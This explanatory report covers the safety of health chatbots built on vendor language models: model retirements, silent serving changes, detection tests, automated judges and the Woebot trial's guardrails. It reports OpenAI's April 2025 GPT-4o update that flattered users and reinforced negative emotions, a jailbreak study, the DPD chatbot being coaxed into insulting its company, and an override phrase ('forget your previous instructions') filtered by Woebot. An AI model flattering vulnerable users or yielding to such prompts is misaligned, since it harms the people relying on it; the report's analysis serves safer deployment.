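The trial of a generative Woebot used text-davinci-003 for most of its generated text and a smaller model, text-curie-001, for the gratitude journal. Both models ran on Microsoft's Azure service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | An ethics board approves the trial |
| 6 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the end of both models; Microsoft closes them to new deployments |
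| 4–27 October 2023 | Participants enter the two-week trial |
| 4 January 2024 | OpenAI shuts both models down on its own service |
| 14 June 2024 | Microsoft retires both models on Azure |
| 23 May 2025 | The results appear |

Microsoft lists both models as retired from Azure on 14 June 2024, the date it had announced in an older notice, *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. It seems to have first planned to retire them on 5 July 2024, the date in an apparently earlier version of the notice quoted in the forum thread *openAI doesnt response after deployment in azure server*.

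When the trial began, both models had been in the process of being phased out for three months. Microsoft allowed deployments created before 6 July 2023 to continue, so Woebot Health must already have had one. By the time the results appeared, nobody had been able to run the tested combination on either service for more than eleven months, so nobody outside the companies could repeat the trial with the same models.

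This did not put patients at risk, because Woebot Health never offered either trial version for general use. The company's account of how it built the guardrails is still useful to other developers. But the clean result for 2,207 replies applies only to those guardrails combined with those models.

The delay was not unusual for a clinical study. The study took 23 months from ethics approval to publication, five months longer than Microsoft's normal lifetime for a generally available model today. A trial of the same length that started on the day a model launched would normally be published after the model had been retired.

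An operator who followed the vendor's advice would have had to change models again. OpenAI recommended replacing text-davinci-003 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it later scheduled for shutdown on 28 September 2026. One of the two successors it then suggested was gpt-5-mini, which was already due to shut down on 11 December 2026. An operator who switched to gpt-5-mini at the last moment would have had to validate it for 74 days of use. A careful operator would have seen the December date in June and picked the other successor, but would still have had to test it.

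### Changes behind a fixed name

Pinning a model version would protect an operator until that version's retirement if the host changed nothing in the meantime. Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model (the numbers set in training) stay fixed, and that security patches do not affect its outputs. Some developers doubt OpenAI's equivalent assurance. In the forum thread *Model comparison pages*, one accused the company, without giving measurements, of making "stealth changes" to dated versions for nearly two years. In another thread, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, a reply insists that snapshots are static and that any change would be a bug.

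Both could be right, because the weights are only one part of what produces a reply. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster by reworking its serving software, and said that the weights had not changed. On 13 March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images, and told developers that they might see better quality and did not need to do anything. As the Thinking Machines experiment showed, small numerical differences in serving can change which token a model picks. OpenAI has not published any comparison of replies from before and after the February change, which may have had no effect on them.

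*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes three overlapping faults in how the company served its Claude models during August and early September. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that accepts much longer texts. It began on 5 August, affecting 0.8 percent of requests. A routine change to traffic balancing then made it worse, and it affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

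The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third was an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware, and it sometimes caused the server to exclude the most probable token. This could matter a great deal in a sentence about medicines. If "not" is the most probable token after "Do" and the server excludes it, the sentence has to continue with something else.

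Anthropic had not retrained any of these models or moved any alias, so pinning a model version gave no protection. The rate of misrouting depended on where the customer rented the model, and on Amazon's hosting service it peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so the failures clustered. Anthropic wrote that it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand, and that its own evaluations had not caught the problems users were reporting.

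### How much behaviour differs between versions

The best-known measurements come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52 to 10 percent.

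The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon showed that these numbers exaggerated the decline. Every number in the prime test was prime, so when the model's usual answer changed from "prime" in March to "not prime" in June, it looked like a loss of ability. In the programming test, the June model had put formatting marks around its code, which counted as a failure even if the code was correct. Chen and his colleagues later repeated the prime test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Accuracy still fell sharply, from 84 percent to 51 percent, which is about what guessing would achieve.

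The criticism is only partly reassuring for a product built around the model, because a harmless change in the model's behavior can break software that depends on the old behavior. Suppose the pharmacy's bot uses a model only to label messages, and the program accepts only the eight exact labels. An updated model might recognize every suicidal statement correctly but return DANGER with formatting marks around it. The program would reject the label and send message 9, "I did not understand." The bot would still never state a dose, but no user would receive message 8. So even a model that only interprets messages needs retesting after an update.

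Chen and his colleagues also asked each model 100 sensitive questions that it should decline to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 percent of them in March and 5 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8 percent. An operator could not have predicted how one model would change from how the other did, even though the same company updated both over the same period.

For *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They checked how often the answers included a warning that the model was not a substitute for professional advice. The share with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 models to just under 1 percent for the 2025 models. The set of models differed from year to year, so the figures describe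 the market rather than updates to a single product. Some of the decline may be justified if newer models are more often right, and the figures don't show whether such disclaimers protect anyone.

An operator who relied on the model to add the warning would have lost it after one or two forced migrations. The platform can prevent this by attaching a fixed disclaimer to every generated answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

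On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively agreeable. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI wrote that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

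The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI concluded that the new signals had weakened the existing signal that had limited flattery.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests. Offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. On the night of Sunday, 27 April, it edited the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

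Within about five days, ChatGPT users had a changed model, then the changed model with new instructions, and then the old model again, all under one name. A chatbot pinned to an older snapshot would have avoided these changes, while one that used an alias following ChatGPT would be exposed to any update of this kind. Agreement was already a known hazard for a product such as Tessa, as the scripted praise for "Don't eat" had shown. The researchers could fix that by rewriting the line, but an operator whose model tends to agree with everything has to wait for the vendor to fix it or change models.

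### Updates that make the model safer

Many updates do improve safety, and an operator who could keep an old model forever would miss them. Chen and his colleagues tested a well-known jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions, on both snapshots of GPT-4. With the jailbreak, the March snapshot answered 78 percent of the sensitive questions, and the June snapshot answered 31 percent.

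At the beginning of October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from mental-health clinicians. It reported the results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In an automated test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 percent of the new model's responses met the company's standard, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standard and did the grading itself, and because it chose hard cases, neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use. But an improvement of that size is probably real, and it matters for health chatbots because it benefits users in danger.

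The vendor's tests of an update do not show that the operator's earlier test results still hold. The vendor measures what it set out to improve, and the operator may need something else. The pharmacy's bot must never state a dose, but no developer has reason to test for that, because an assistant that can explain the usual dose of a common painkiller is more useful to most people. A general improvement in helpfulness could make the bot break this rule more often, and only tests of the pharmacy's own bot would show whether it had.

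Operators also adapt their instructions to the faults of the model they have. Suppose the pharmacy's first model was so cautious that it refused to explain what a leaflet is, so the platform added the line "Answer the user's question; do not refuse unless you must." With that line, the model gave harmless explanations and the tests went well. A later model might follow instructions more faithfully, which its developer would rightly consider an improvement. But given the same line and a question about two missed pills, it might tell the user how many to take.

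## Why the change goes unseen, and how it can be detected

If an update led the pharmacy's bot to tell users how many missed pills to take, the pharmacy would probably find out late. Operators usually monitor whether a chatbot is running, how fast it answers and how many people use it, and bad advice doesn't worsen any of these measures.

### What ordinary monitoring records

A server counts a request as successful when a reply comes back in the expected format. "Take one now and skip the other" meets that condition, so the software reports no error. Some figures may even improve. If the pharmacy tracks how often its bot sends messages 6 and 9, the two that leave a question unanswered, the count drops once a model answers these questions. Conversations also get longer, and a manager could mistake both changes for progress. User ratings can mislead too, as they did when OpenAI tested its overly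 agreeable version of GPT-4o.

Reading a few replies may not reveal the problem, because generated text is usually fluent and sounds reasonable. A crisis alarm that keeps looping is obviously a fault, but advice to cut 500 calories a day may not seem wrong to people who have read the same thing in magazines. The two users whose conversations exposed Tessa's advice both worked in the eating disorder field. A user who wanted a calorie target might have welcomed the advice instead of reporting it.

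The product's reputation also delays discovery. An updated bot keeps its name and is still described as evidence-based, so staff may doubt a person who complains, as NEDA's staff did at first.

The people who can read the conversations may not know what the bot must never say. Cass ran Tessa and could search its messages, but it was NEDA and the researchers who knew how dangerous weight-loss advice was for Tessa's users. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes a similar problem for companies that rent language models. Proposals for continuous monitoring assign it to the company using the model, but that company doesn't make the changes or see when they happen, and the model's replies don't show that earlier test results no longer apply.

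Researchers have also often neglected to monitor harm. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a systematic review in which only two of many trials explicitly monitored adverse events, though more recent studies have begun to.

### A delivery company's chatbot

A failure that anyone can recognize comes to light much sooner. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp asked the support chatbot of DPD, a delivery company, for help with a missing parcel. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, he found it useless and asked it to recommend better delivery firms and exaggerate its hatred of DPD. The chatbot called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world, criticized the company in a haiku and swore at him. He posted about the exchange on 18 January, according to TechInformed, and the BBC reported that one post had 800,000 views within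 24 hours.

DPD said that it had operated an AI element in its chat "successfully for a number of years" and that an error had occurred "after a system update yesterday". It switched the element off.

The company did not explain whether the update had changed the model, its instructions or a filter, or whether a supplier had made it. Fortune (2024) got no immediate reply to its request for comment. It is also unclear whether the older AI element wrote its own replies. ChatGPT had been public for little more than a year, so the element may only have classified questions for much of the time it was in use, but this is a guess. The weakness could also be older than the update. The chatbot produced insults because a customer asked for them, and perhaps nobody had asked before.

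If DPD's account is right, a customer exposed the fault within about a day. People share screenshots of a delivery chatbot swearing because it's entertaining, but few would share one of a health chatbot recommending two pills.

People can also blame the wrong component for a visible fault. In early 2026, Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, talked to customers about its mother. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) reports that the remarks seem to have come from scripts written years earlier, though the language model that Olive runs on was the obvious suspect. Customers probably triggered the scripts by typing something resembling a birth date. Without a log of which component produced each message, an operator can easily repair the wrong one.

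### How many replies someone has to read

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, about the share that Cass reported for Tessa's last weekend. The chance that *n* randomly chosen replies include at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 18 percent for 200 replies, 63 percent for 1,000, and 95 percent for about 3,000 (the rule of three again).

A reviewer who reads 200 replies a month would need five months on average to reach the first harmful one. If the bot sends 10,000 replies a month, users will have received about 50 harmful replies by then. The reviewer has a 9 percent chance of still having seen none after a year.

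This assumes the reviewer recognizes every harmful reply. If the reviewer misses half, the number to read doubles to 6,000. Experts do miss things, as the pharmacists in Jones and colleagues' study did.

How the reviewer picks replies also matters, because harmful ones tend to cluster. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, each conversation has 20 replies, and each affected conversation contains five harmful ones. Then one conversation in 250 is affected, and a reviewer who reads ten whole conversations, or 200 replies, has only a 4 percent chance of finding one. Picking single replies from 200 different conversations raises the chance to 18 percent again. The reviewer still has to see what the user wrote before each reply.

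The work is tedious but manageable for a small service. At 15 seconds each, 3,000 generated replies would take twelve and a half hours.

If a bot is supposed to be fully scripted, a short program can compare every outgoing message with the approved list and report any that isn't on it, so reviewing a sample is unnecessary. This check would have caught Tessa's first generated answer, whatever it said. To run it, NEDA would have needed the messages from Cass and a complete list of the approved ones.

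### Asking the same questions again

Once an operator has allowed generated text, it can run a simple test by asking the bot fixed questions on a schedule. The pharmacy might write 20 questions that could lead the bot to state a dose, such as the one about missed pills. When it finishes validating the bot, it sends each question three times and stores the replies. It then repeats this every night and uses a program to search the new replies for numbers next to words such as "pill" or "mg".

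If an update raises the chance that a reply includes a dose from zero to 5 percent, and replies are independent, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the first night's 60 replies will include one. If the update raises the chance to only one in 1,000, that figure falls to 6 percent.

The pharmacy has to send these questions through the chat window its users see. A test sent directly to the model's developer bypasses the platform's hidden instructions and features, so it could not have revealed that Cass had added a question feature to Tessa.

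Facchini repeated one such test over 13 months. Models from five providers decided whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, one was still available under the same identifier a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. A test that checked only whether the bias existed would have missed this change. The comparison involved a single model, so it is weak evidence of how common such changes are.

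Fixed questions can also help identify a model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions that the genuine model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. The method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a supplier, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. However, so few checks are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17 percent, which would mean about one false alarm a week if the test ran nightly.

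A fixed set of test questions misses any fault that nobody thought to test for. It also becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting the bot until it passes.

### Comparing two samples of replies

A model can answer the same question in many ways, so one unfamiliar reply doesn't prove that it has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of replies instead. The tester sends the same prompts on two occasions, for example on the day of validation and again today. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same character. It then calculates

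average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Suppose the bot answers one question with either "Ask your pharmacist" or "Check the leaflet", and the program scores a pair of replies as 1 if they are identical and 0 if they differ. If the old bot gave each answer half the time, the probability that two old replies match is 0.5. If the new bot gives the first answer 90 percent of the time, the probability that two new replies match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The probability that an old reply matches a new one is 0.5. The result is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32, compared with zero for an unchanged bot.

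Real samples rarely give exactly zero, so the program must estimate how large a value chance alone could produce. It can pool the two sets of replies, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the value, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the test reports a change.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real change. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the median power was 77.4 percent. They tried changes such as adding a hidden watermark and storing the model's weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run. The test was much weaker against the mildest loss of precision. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a completely different model, but it distinguished some pairs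 of Llama models only about three times in four.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from the summer of 2024 on 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services gave replies that differed from those of the model Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. Together AI's services all passed, and the paper discloses the connection.

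A large difference didn't always matter to users. In programming tasks, the size of the test result explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

Later work adapts the comparison to other situations. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model picks each of several fixed options, such as software tools. The same calculation would suit a reminder bot whose model returns only one of eight labels. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one reply to each prompt from the service and ranks its tokens against replies, typically 100, from a trusted copy of the model. The tester has to run that copy, which is impossible if the developer keeps the weights private.

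### Cheaper tests for frequent use

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a model for changes every hour. Each request sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Most changes to a model shift these probabilities slightly. The probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over several requests.

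Many services don't reveal token probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding short prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely output. Even at temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

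The researchers tested these methods on models they had deliberately altered. The table gives each method's AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the method separates altered from unaltered models perfectly.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks | What the service has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | Ordinary replies |
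| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 | Ordinary replies |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 | Access to probabilities |
| Tied tokens | 0.9 | $2.20 | A very low temperature |

The last row comes from the later study, which used more models, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Model equality testing probably scores worse here than in its designers' simulations because many of the alterations were much smaller, and some were a single step of extra training.

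Each cheap method works with only some services. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, 23 percent of the services that responded returned token probabilities. The later study found tied prompts on 78 percent of 131 inexpensive services. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default temperature, which rules out the most sensitive form of the tied-token method.

The researchers used token probabilities to monitor 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was in the 19 OpenAI services, and 34 affected models with published weights. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not answer. The researchers also used tied tokens to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found eight changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that Together AI had redirected requests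 for one Mistral model to a larger model. The causes of most of the others remain unconfirmed.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A nightly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate raises about 18 a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a running score that triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of real changes. In the tied-token study, the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

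None of these comparisons tests whether the new replies are safe. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to be only a superficial difference in how a service turned tokens into text, because the probabilities had stayed the same. A real change may also be an improvement, such as better replies to suicidal users.

Conversely, a bot can become more dangerous without any change to its model. Its users may change, as Tessa's did when the helpline's closure became news, or the model may have had a fault since validation. Comparing its replies with earlier ones would not detect either problem. An alarm from such a comparison is a good reason to repeat the safety tests, but they are still needed when there is no alarm.

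### Automated judges of transcripts

A second language model can read far more conversations than people can and look for harm directly. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, ASTRA, on 100 invented therapy conversations with a chatbot. Three licensed clinicians wrote the conversations, with instructions to make about half of the risky behaviour subtle. ASTRA, a fixed version of GPT-5, checked each conversation for eight kinds of problem. Two people did the same, and a third settled their disagreements.

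The judge identified every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms, but it was less reliable at detecting the chatbot's own failures. It detected 74 percent of cases in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or responded badly to it, and 68 percent of rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks. The judge made at least one error in 22 of the 100 conversations. An operator checking whether an update has made the chatbot unsafe mainly needs the judge to detect bad replies, the task it did less well.

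Failures were common in the clinicians' conversations but are rare in real use. Suppose ten conversations in 10,000 include a dangerous reply to a suicidal user. A judge that recognizes 74 percent of them would find about seven. The judge raised no false alarms in this category when tested, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be as high as 5 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, it would flag about 100 harmless conversations along with the seven dangerous ones. People could read all of these in a day or two, so the judge would still be useful, although it would miss three dangerous conversations.

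Szoke and colleagues used invented conversations partly because real failures are so rare that people would have to read huge numbers of confidential transcripts to find enough. They write that ASTRA is not ready for real-world use. The results may not hold for another model, or for the same model later. They suggest having the judge assess each transcript several times and taking a majority vote, which would reduce random errors but not errors the judge makes every time.

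The judge also needs the operator's rules. ASTRA's eight categories don't mention doses or calorie targets, and a judge with only general instructions could easily approve a polite, conventional answer about missed pills. The judge needs to be tested again whenever its instructions change. After the researchers expanded one category to cover harm to minors, the share of rude or inappropriate remarks that ASTRA caught fell from 79 to 55 percent, although there were so few cases that the drop may have been chance.

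### Choosing what people read

If the software records which component wrote each message, reviewers can skip the scripted ones. If the model writes one reply in 100 and a tenth of its replies are harmful, reviewers would need to read about 30 replies instead of about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful reply.

Reviewers can also start with conversations that a judge has flagged or replies that contain numbers. But they need to read a random sample of the rest too, or they won't know how many harmful replies are missing from the selection.

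They also need to know which replies are dangerous for this bot's users. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team tested a generative therapy chatbot called Therabot, argues in the American Academy's publication that each condition requires its own safety measure. For eating disorders, one such measure would be how often a chatbot reinforces harmful weight-loss behaviour.

Woebot Health combined this kind of clinical knowledge with access to the conversations. Its founder, Alison Darcy, describes a safety committee made up of the chief clinical officer, a physician in charge of regulatory affairs and a paid outside physician. Other staff collected users' reports, sent surveys, and read and labelled conversations to measure how well the software detected worrying language. Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. That is reassuring,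 but the company could detect only harm that reached it through one of these routes.

Darcy also warns that such a system is expensive and slow, and that the cost may encourage companies to act as if they were unregulated. NEDA, which paid nothing for Tessa, could hardly have afforded a comparable staff.

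## Ways to limit the generative model, and their measured results

An operator could avoid most of this monitoring by keeping its chatbot scripted. Many add a generative model anyway, because scripted chatbots respond poorly to anything their writers didn't foresee. When the rule-based Lilobot failed to recognize a message, it sent a line about the simulated child's current goal, such as "I want you to call my school", regardless of what the trainee had asked. *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling*, a 2024 study protocol, argues that scripted agents need a lot of handwritten material and tend to sound unnatural, impersonal or repetitive, which makes them less effective.

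Scripts may also lose users. In Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson, who helped develop Therabot, says people stop using digital therapies because everybody gets the same content. The article cites research in which only 4 percent of people who downloaded a mental-health app were still using it after 15 days. That figure covers such apps in general, so it doesn't show that scripts made people leave. Jacobson also says a rule-based program has to take problems one at a time, even when they are connected, as when someone drinks to cope with social anxiety.

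In direct comparisons of scripted and generative chatbots, the gain in engagement has been small. Al Owayyed and colleagues found that people who tried both versions of Lilobot had a better attitude to the generative one (0.86 against 0.13 on a scale from −3 to 3) but rated the two almost equally engaging (2.01 against 1.84).

### Whether generative chatbots help people more

The best-known evidence in favour of generative chatbots is now old. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 randomized trials of chatbots that used some form of AI. Compared with control groups, users improved by 0.64 standard deviations on depression (95% interval 0.17 to 1.12) and 0.70 on distress (0.18 to 1.22), but overall well-being did not clearly improve. The effects were larger for generative chatbots, but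 only four trials tested one. The other eleven, including the 2017 Woebot trial, tested programs that chose among stored replies. Of the four generative trials, one used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and another lasted 20 minutes. Because the comparison is between separate trials, the larger effects may also be due to differences in users or control groups.

A later review, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller benefit. It pooled 14 trials of generative and hybrid chatbots with 6,314 participants and calculated an average effect of 0.30 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.59). Its prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie, runs from −0.85 to 1.67, so the next chatbot could plausibly help its users a great deal or make them clearly worse. The review excluded trials whose control group also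 used a chatbot, so it can't show whether a generative chatbot does better than a script.

The benefits may not last either. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials (6,089 participants) in which various kinds of chatbots reduced depression, anxiety and stress in the short term but not consistently at later follow-ups.

Hepburn reports that after four weeks, symptoms among users of Therabot, a generative chatbot, had fallen by about 51 percent for depression, 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for eating disorders. Such percentages can overstate a chatbot's effect, because some people recover without one. Clinicians and researchers also reviewed Therabot's replies during the trial and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones, such as medical advice. The results therefore apply to a chatbot supervised by staff, and an operator who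 installed only the software could not count on the same results.

Scripted chatbots have continued to do well. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested ED ESSI, a chatbot that gives people waiting for eating-disorder treatment a single 30-minute session. Former patients and health professionals helped design it and chose a rule-based program as the safest kind. Thirty people used the chatbot and 30 received information sheets on the same subjects.

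Over three months, average scores on a questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms, scored from 0 to 6, fell from 4.0 to 3.1 in the chatbot group and from 4.0 to 3.7 in the control group. By then, 93 percent of the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 70 percent of the control group. The abstract also reports a significantly greater reduction in depression, but the groups' changes over time did not differ significantly (p = .251). Only the fall within the chatbot group was significant. The trial was small, and everyone involved knew who had received the chatbot, which may have influenced the participants' answers.

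JEM, another scripted chatbot, teaches people about eating disorders and body image. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 230 survey responses from its first six months in each country. Average usability scores out of 100 were 86.5 in Australia and 89.5 in Canada, and 92 percent of respondents had found the information they wanted. However, JEM had about 8,200 sessions in those periods, and satisfied users may have been more willing to fill in a survey. The evaluation had no control group and did not measure eating-disorder symptoms. Users reported no adverse events, but the researchers did not assess every safety outcome.

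A scripted chatbot can therefore be useful, at least when the task is narrow. None of these studies shows how ED ESSI or JEM would have performed with a generative model added. Finding out would require a trial comparing two versions of the same product.

### The Woebot trial

Campellone and colleagues ran such a trial in October and November 2023. They assigned 160 American adults to a generative version of Woebot (81 people) or a rules-based version (79 people) for two weeks. Both versions asked users how they felt, helped them question negative thoughts and offered a gratitude journal.

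In the generative version, a classifier checked user text for concerning language before any of it reached the language model. The company defined concerning language as a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of such harm. If the classifier flagged a message, the program would offer a list of helplines and would not send the text to the model. A message such as "I'm depressed" expresses no such intent, so it passes. A vaguer remark about not wanting to be here might also pass, because the definition is narrow.

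A second classifier labels the message as on or off topic. The company trained it with examples from internal tests of Woebot's questions and possible answers. Gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" count as off topic, and the program steers the user back to the exercise. Requests for help and messages that are understandable despite typing errors count as on topic.

The program then puts the message into a prompt with a short set of rules. Under these rules, the model must not diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words. If it can't answer, it should apologize and repeat its request. The model usually follows these rules but isn't guaranteed to.

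Microsoft's content filter checks both the prompt and the model's draft. Finally, the company's own software confirms that the draft has the required format and contains no banned words. In an example from Campellone and colleagues, the reply that reached the user said that the day's stress seemed to have left the user feeling down and asked whether that was right, and the user answered "pretty much".

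The two versions differed most at this step. Users agreed with the generative version's account of their problem in 286 of 292 cases (98 percent), and with the scripted version's in 178 of 258 (69 percent). The researchers used this agreement as their measure of accuracy. Each user gave several responses, so the responses were not independent. But even if each user had given the same response every time, the gap would be about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

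The benefit of this accuracy is less clear. The sample reply mostly repeats what the user has just written, so it is easy to agree with. Feeling understood may help people in therapy, but the trial did not measure whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved.

The two versions were similar on most other measures. Average satisfaction out of 32 was 23.5 with the generative version and 24 with the scripted one. Users of the scripted version had more sessions (12.7 against 10.7) and exchanged more messages (342 against 267), though on slightly fewer days. Two thirds of the generative group correctly guessed which version they had, compared with one third of the scripted group. If everyone guessed, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so they apparently couldn't tell the difference.

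Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users and saw no guardrail fail. After the trial, two team members checked each of the 2,207 generated replies for medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. They found none. As calculated earlier, this result still allows for failures among up to 3.7 percent of users.

They flagged four replies as undesired. Three were the Spanish replies to one user, which are counted as passes in the results section but called a "guardrail break" in the discussion. The fourth went to someone who had written only that they were hungover. The model replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". To someone trying to stop drinking, this could be the most harmful sentence in the trial. It passed because none of the four guardrail rules concerned alcohol, so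 the perfect guardrail score means only that the model broke none of those rules.

The trial was too small to establish that the versions were equally good, and it covered only a few of Woebot's features. All the authors worked for Woebot Health, and members of the study team did the coding. The paper doesn't report how many replies each guardrail stopped, so fewer guardrails might have produced the same clean record. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing them one at a time to find out. The first classifier raised an alarm 19 times in the generative group and 14 times in the scripted group, but the paper doesn't report how many suicidal statements it missed.

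### How much harm a filter can remove

A filter's effect is easy to calculate under the strong assumption that it catches a fixed share of harmful replies. Suppose one generated reply in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95 percent of harmful replies. The rate reaching users falls to 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. In a million replies, users would receive 50 harmful ones instead of 1,000. If the filter caught 74 percent, they would receive 260. The automated judge in Szoke and colleagues' study caught 74 percent of a chatbot's bad replies about self-harm.

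The simple calculation assumes that the filter's misses are independent of the model's errors, so that it catches 95 percent of the harmful replies this particular model writes. Developers usually measure the catch rate on a collection of test replies, which may be easier to catch. Suppose the collection has 90 blatant replies, all of which the filter catches, and ten subtle ones, of which it catches five, for a score of 95 percent. But the model's developer has trained it not to write blatantly harmful text, so nearly all its harmful replies may be subtle. The filter then catches only half of them, and 500 harmful replies per million reach users, ten times as many as the simple calculation predicts.

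The filter can also miss the same problems as the model. If both were trained on texts that treat a daily calorie deficit as ordinary advice, the model will recommend one and the filter will let it through. A filter can also fail because it doesn't cover the language the model uses. When Woebot's model answered in Spanish, an English list of banned words would have caught little.

A second filter helps only if it catches harmful replies that the first one misses. If a model produces 1,000 harmful replies per million, and two filters each catch 95 percent of them with independent misses, 2.5 per million get through both. If both filters miss the same replies, 50 per million get through, as many as with one filter.

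A filter is also more likely to let a harmful reply through when a user keeps asking. Suppose someone repeatedly asks for a calorie target, the model writes a new harmful draft each time, and the filter has a 1 in 20 chance of missing each draft. After ten requests, the chance that at least one draft has reached the user is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Some filters provide a guarantee by construction. If Woebot's program always compares drafts with its banned list, no generated reply can contain a word on that list. The pharmacy could likewise block every draft that contains a digit or a number word. Its bot would then never send "take 40 mg" or "take two", and a reviewer could prove this by reading a few lines of code. But the bot could still send "take the ones you missed" or "double up tonight", which state a dose without a number. The pharmacy can add "double" to the list, but it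 can't list every way of stating a dose, so a word list can't guarantee that the bot never states one.

### What wrongly blocked replies cost

Since most replies are harmless, even an accurate filter blocks more harmless replies than harmful ones. If a filter checks a million replies and blocks 950 harmful ones but also 2 percent of the harmless ones, it blocks about 20,000 harmless replies, or 21 for each harmful one. A stricter setting blocks more harmful replies but makes this ratio worse.

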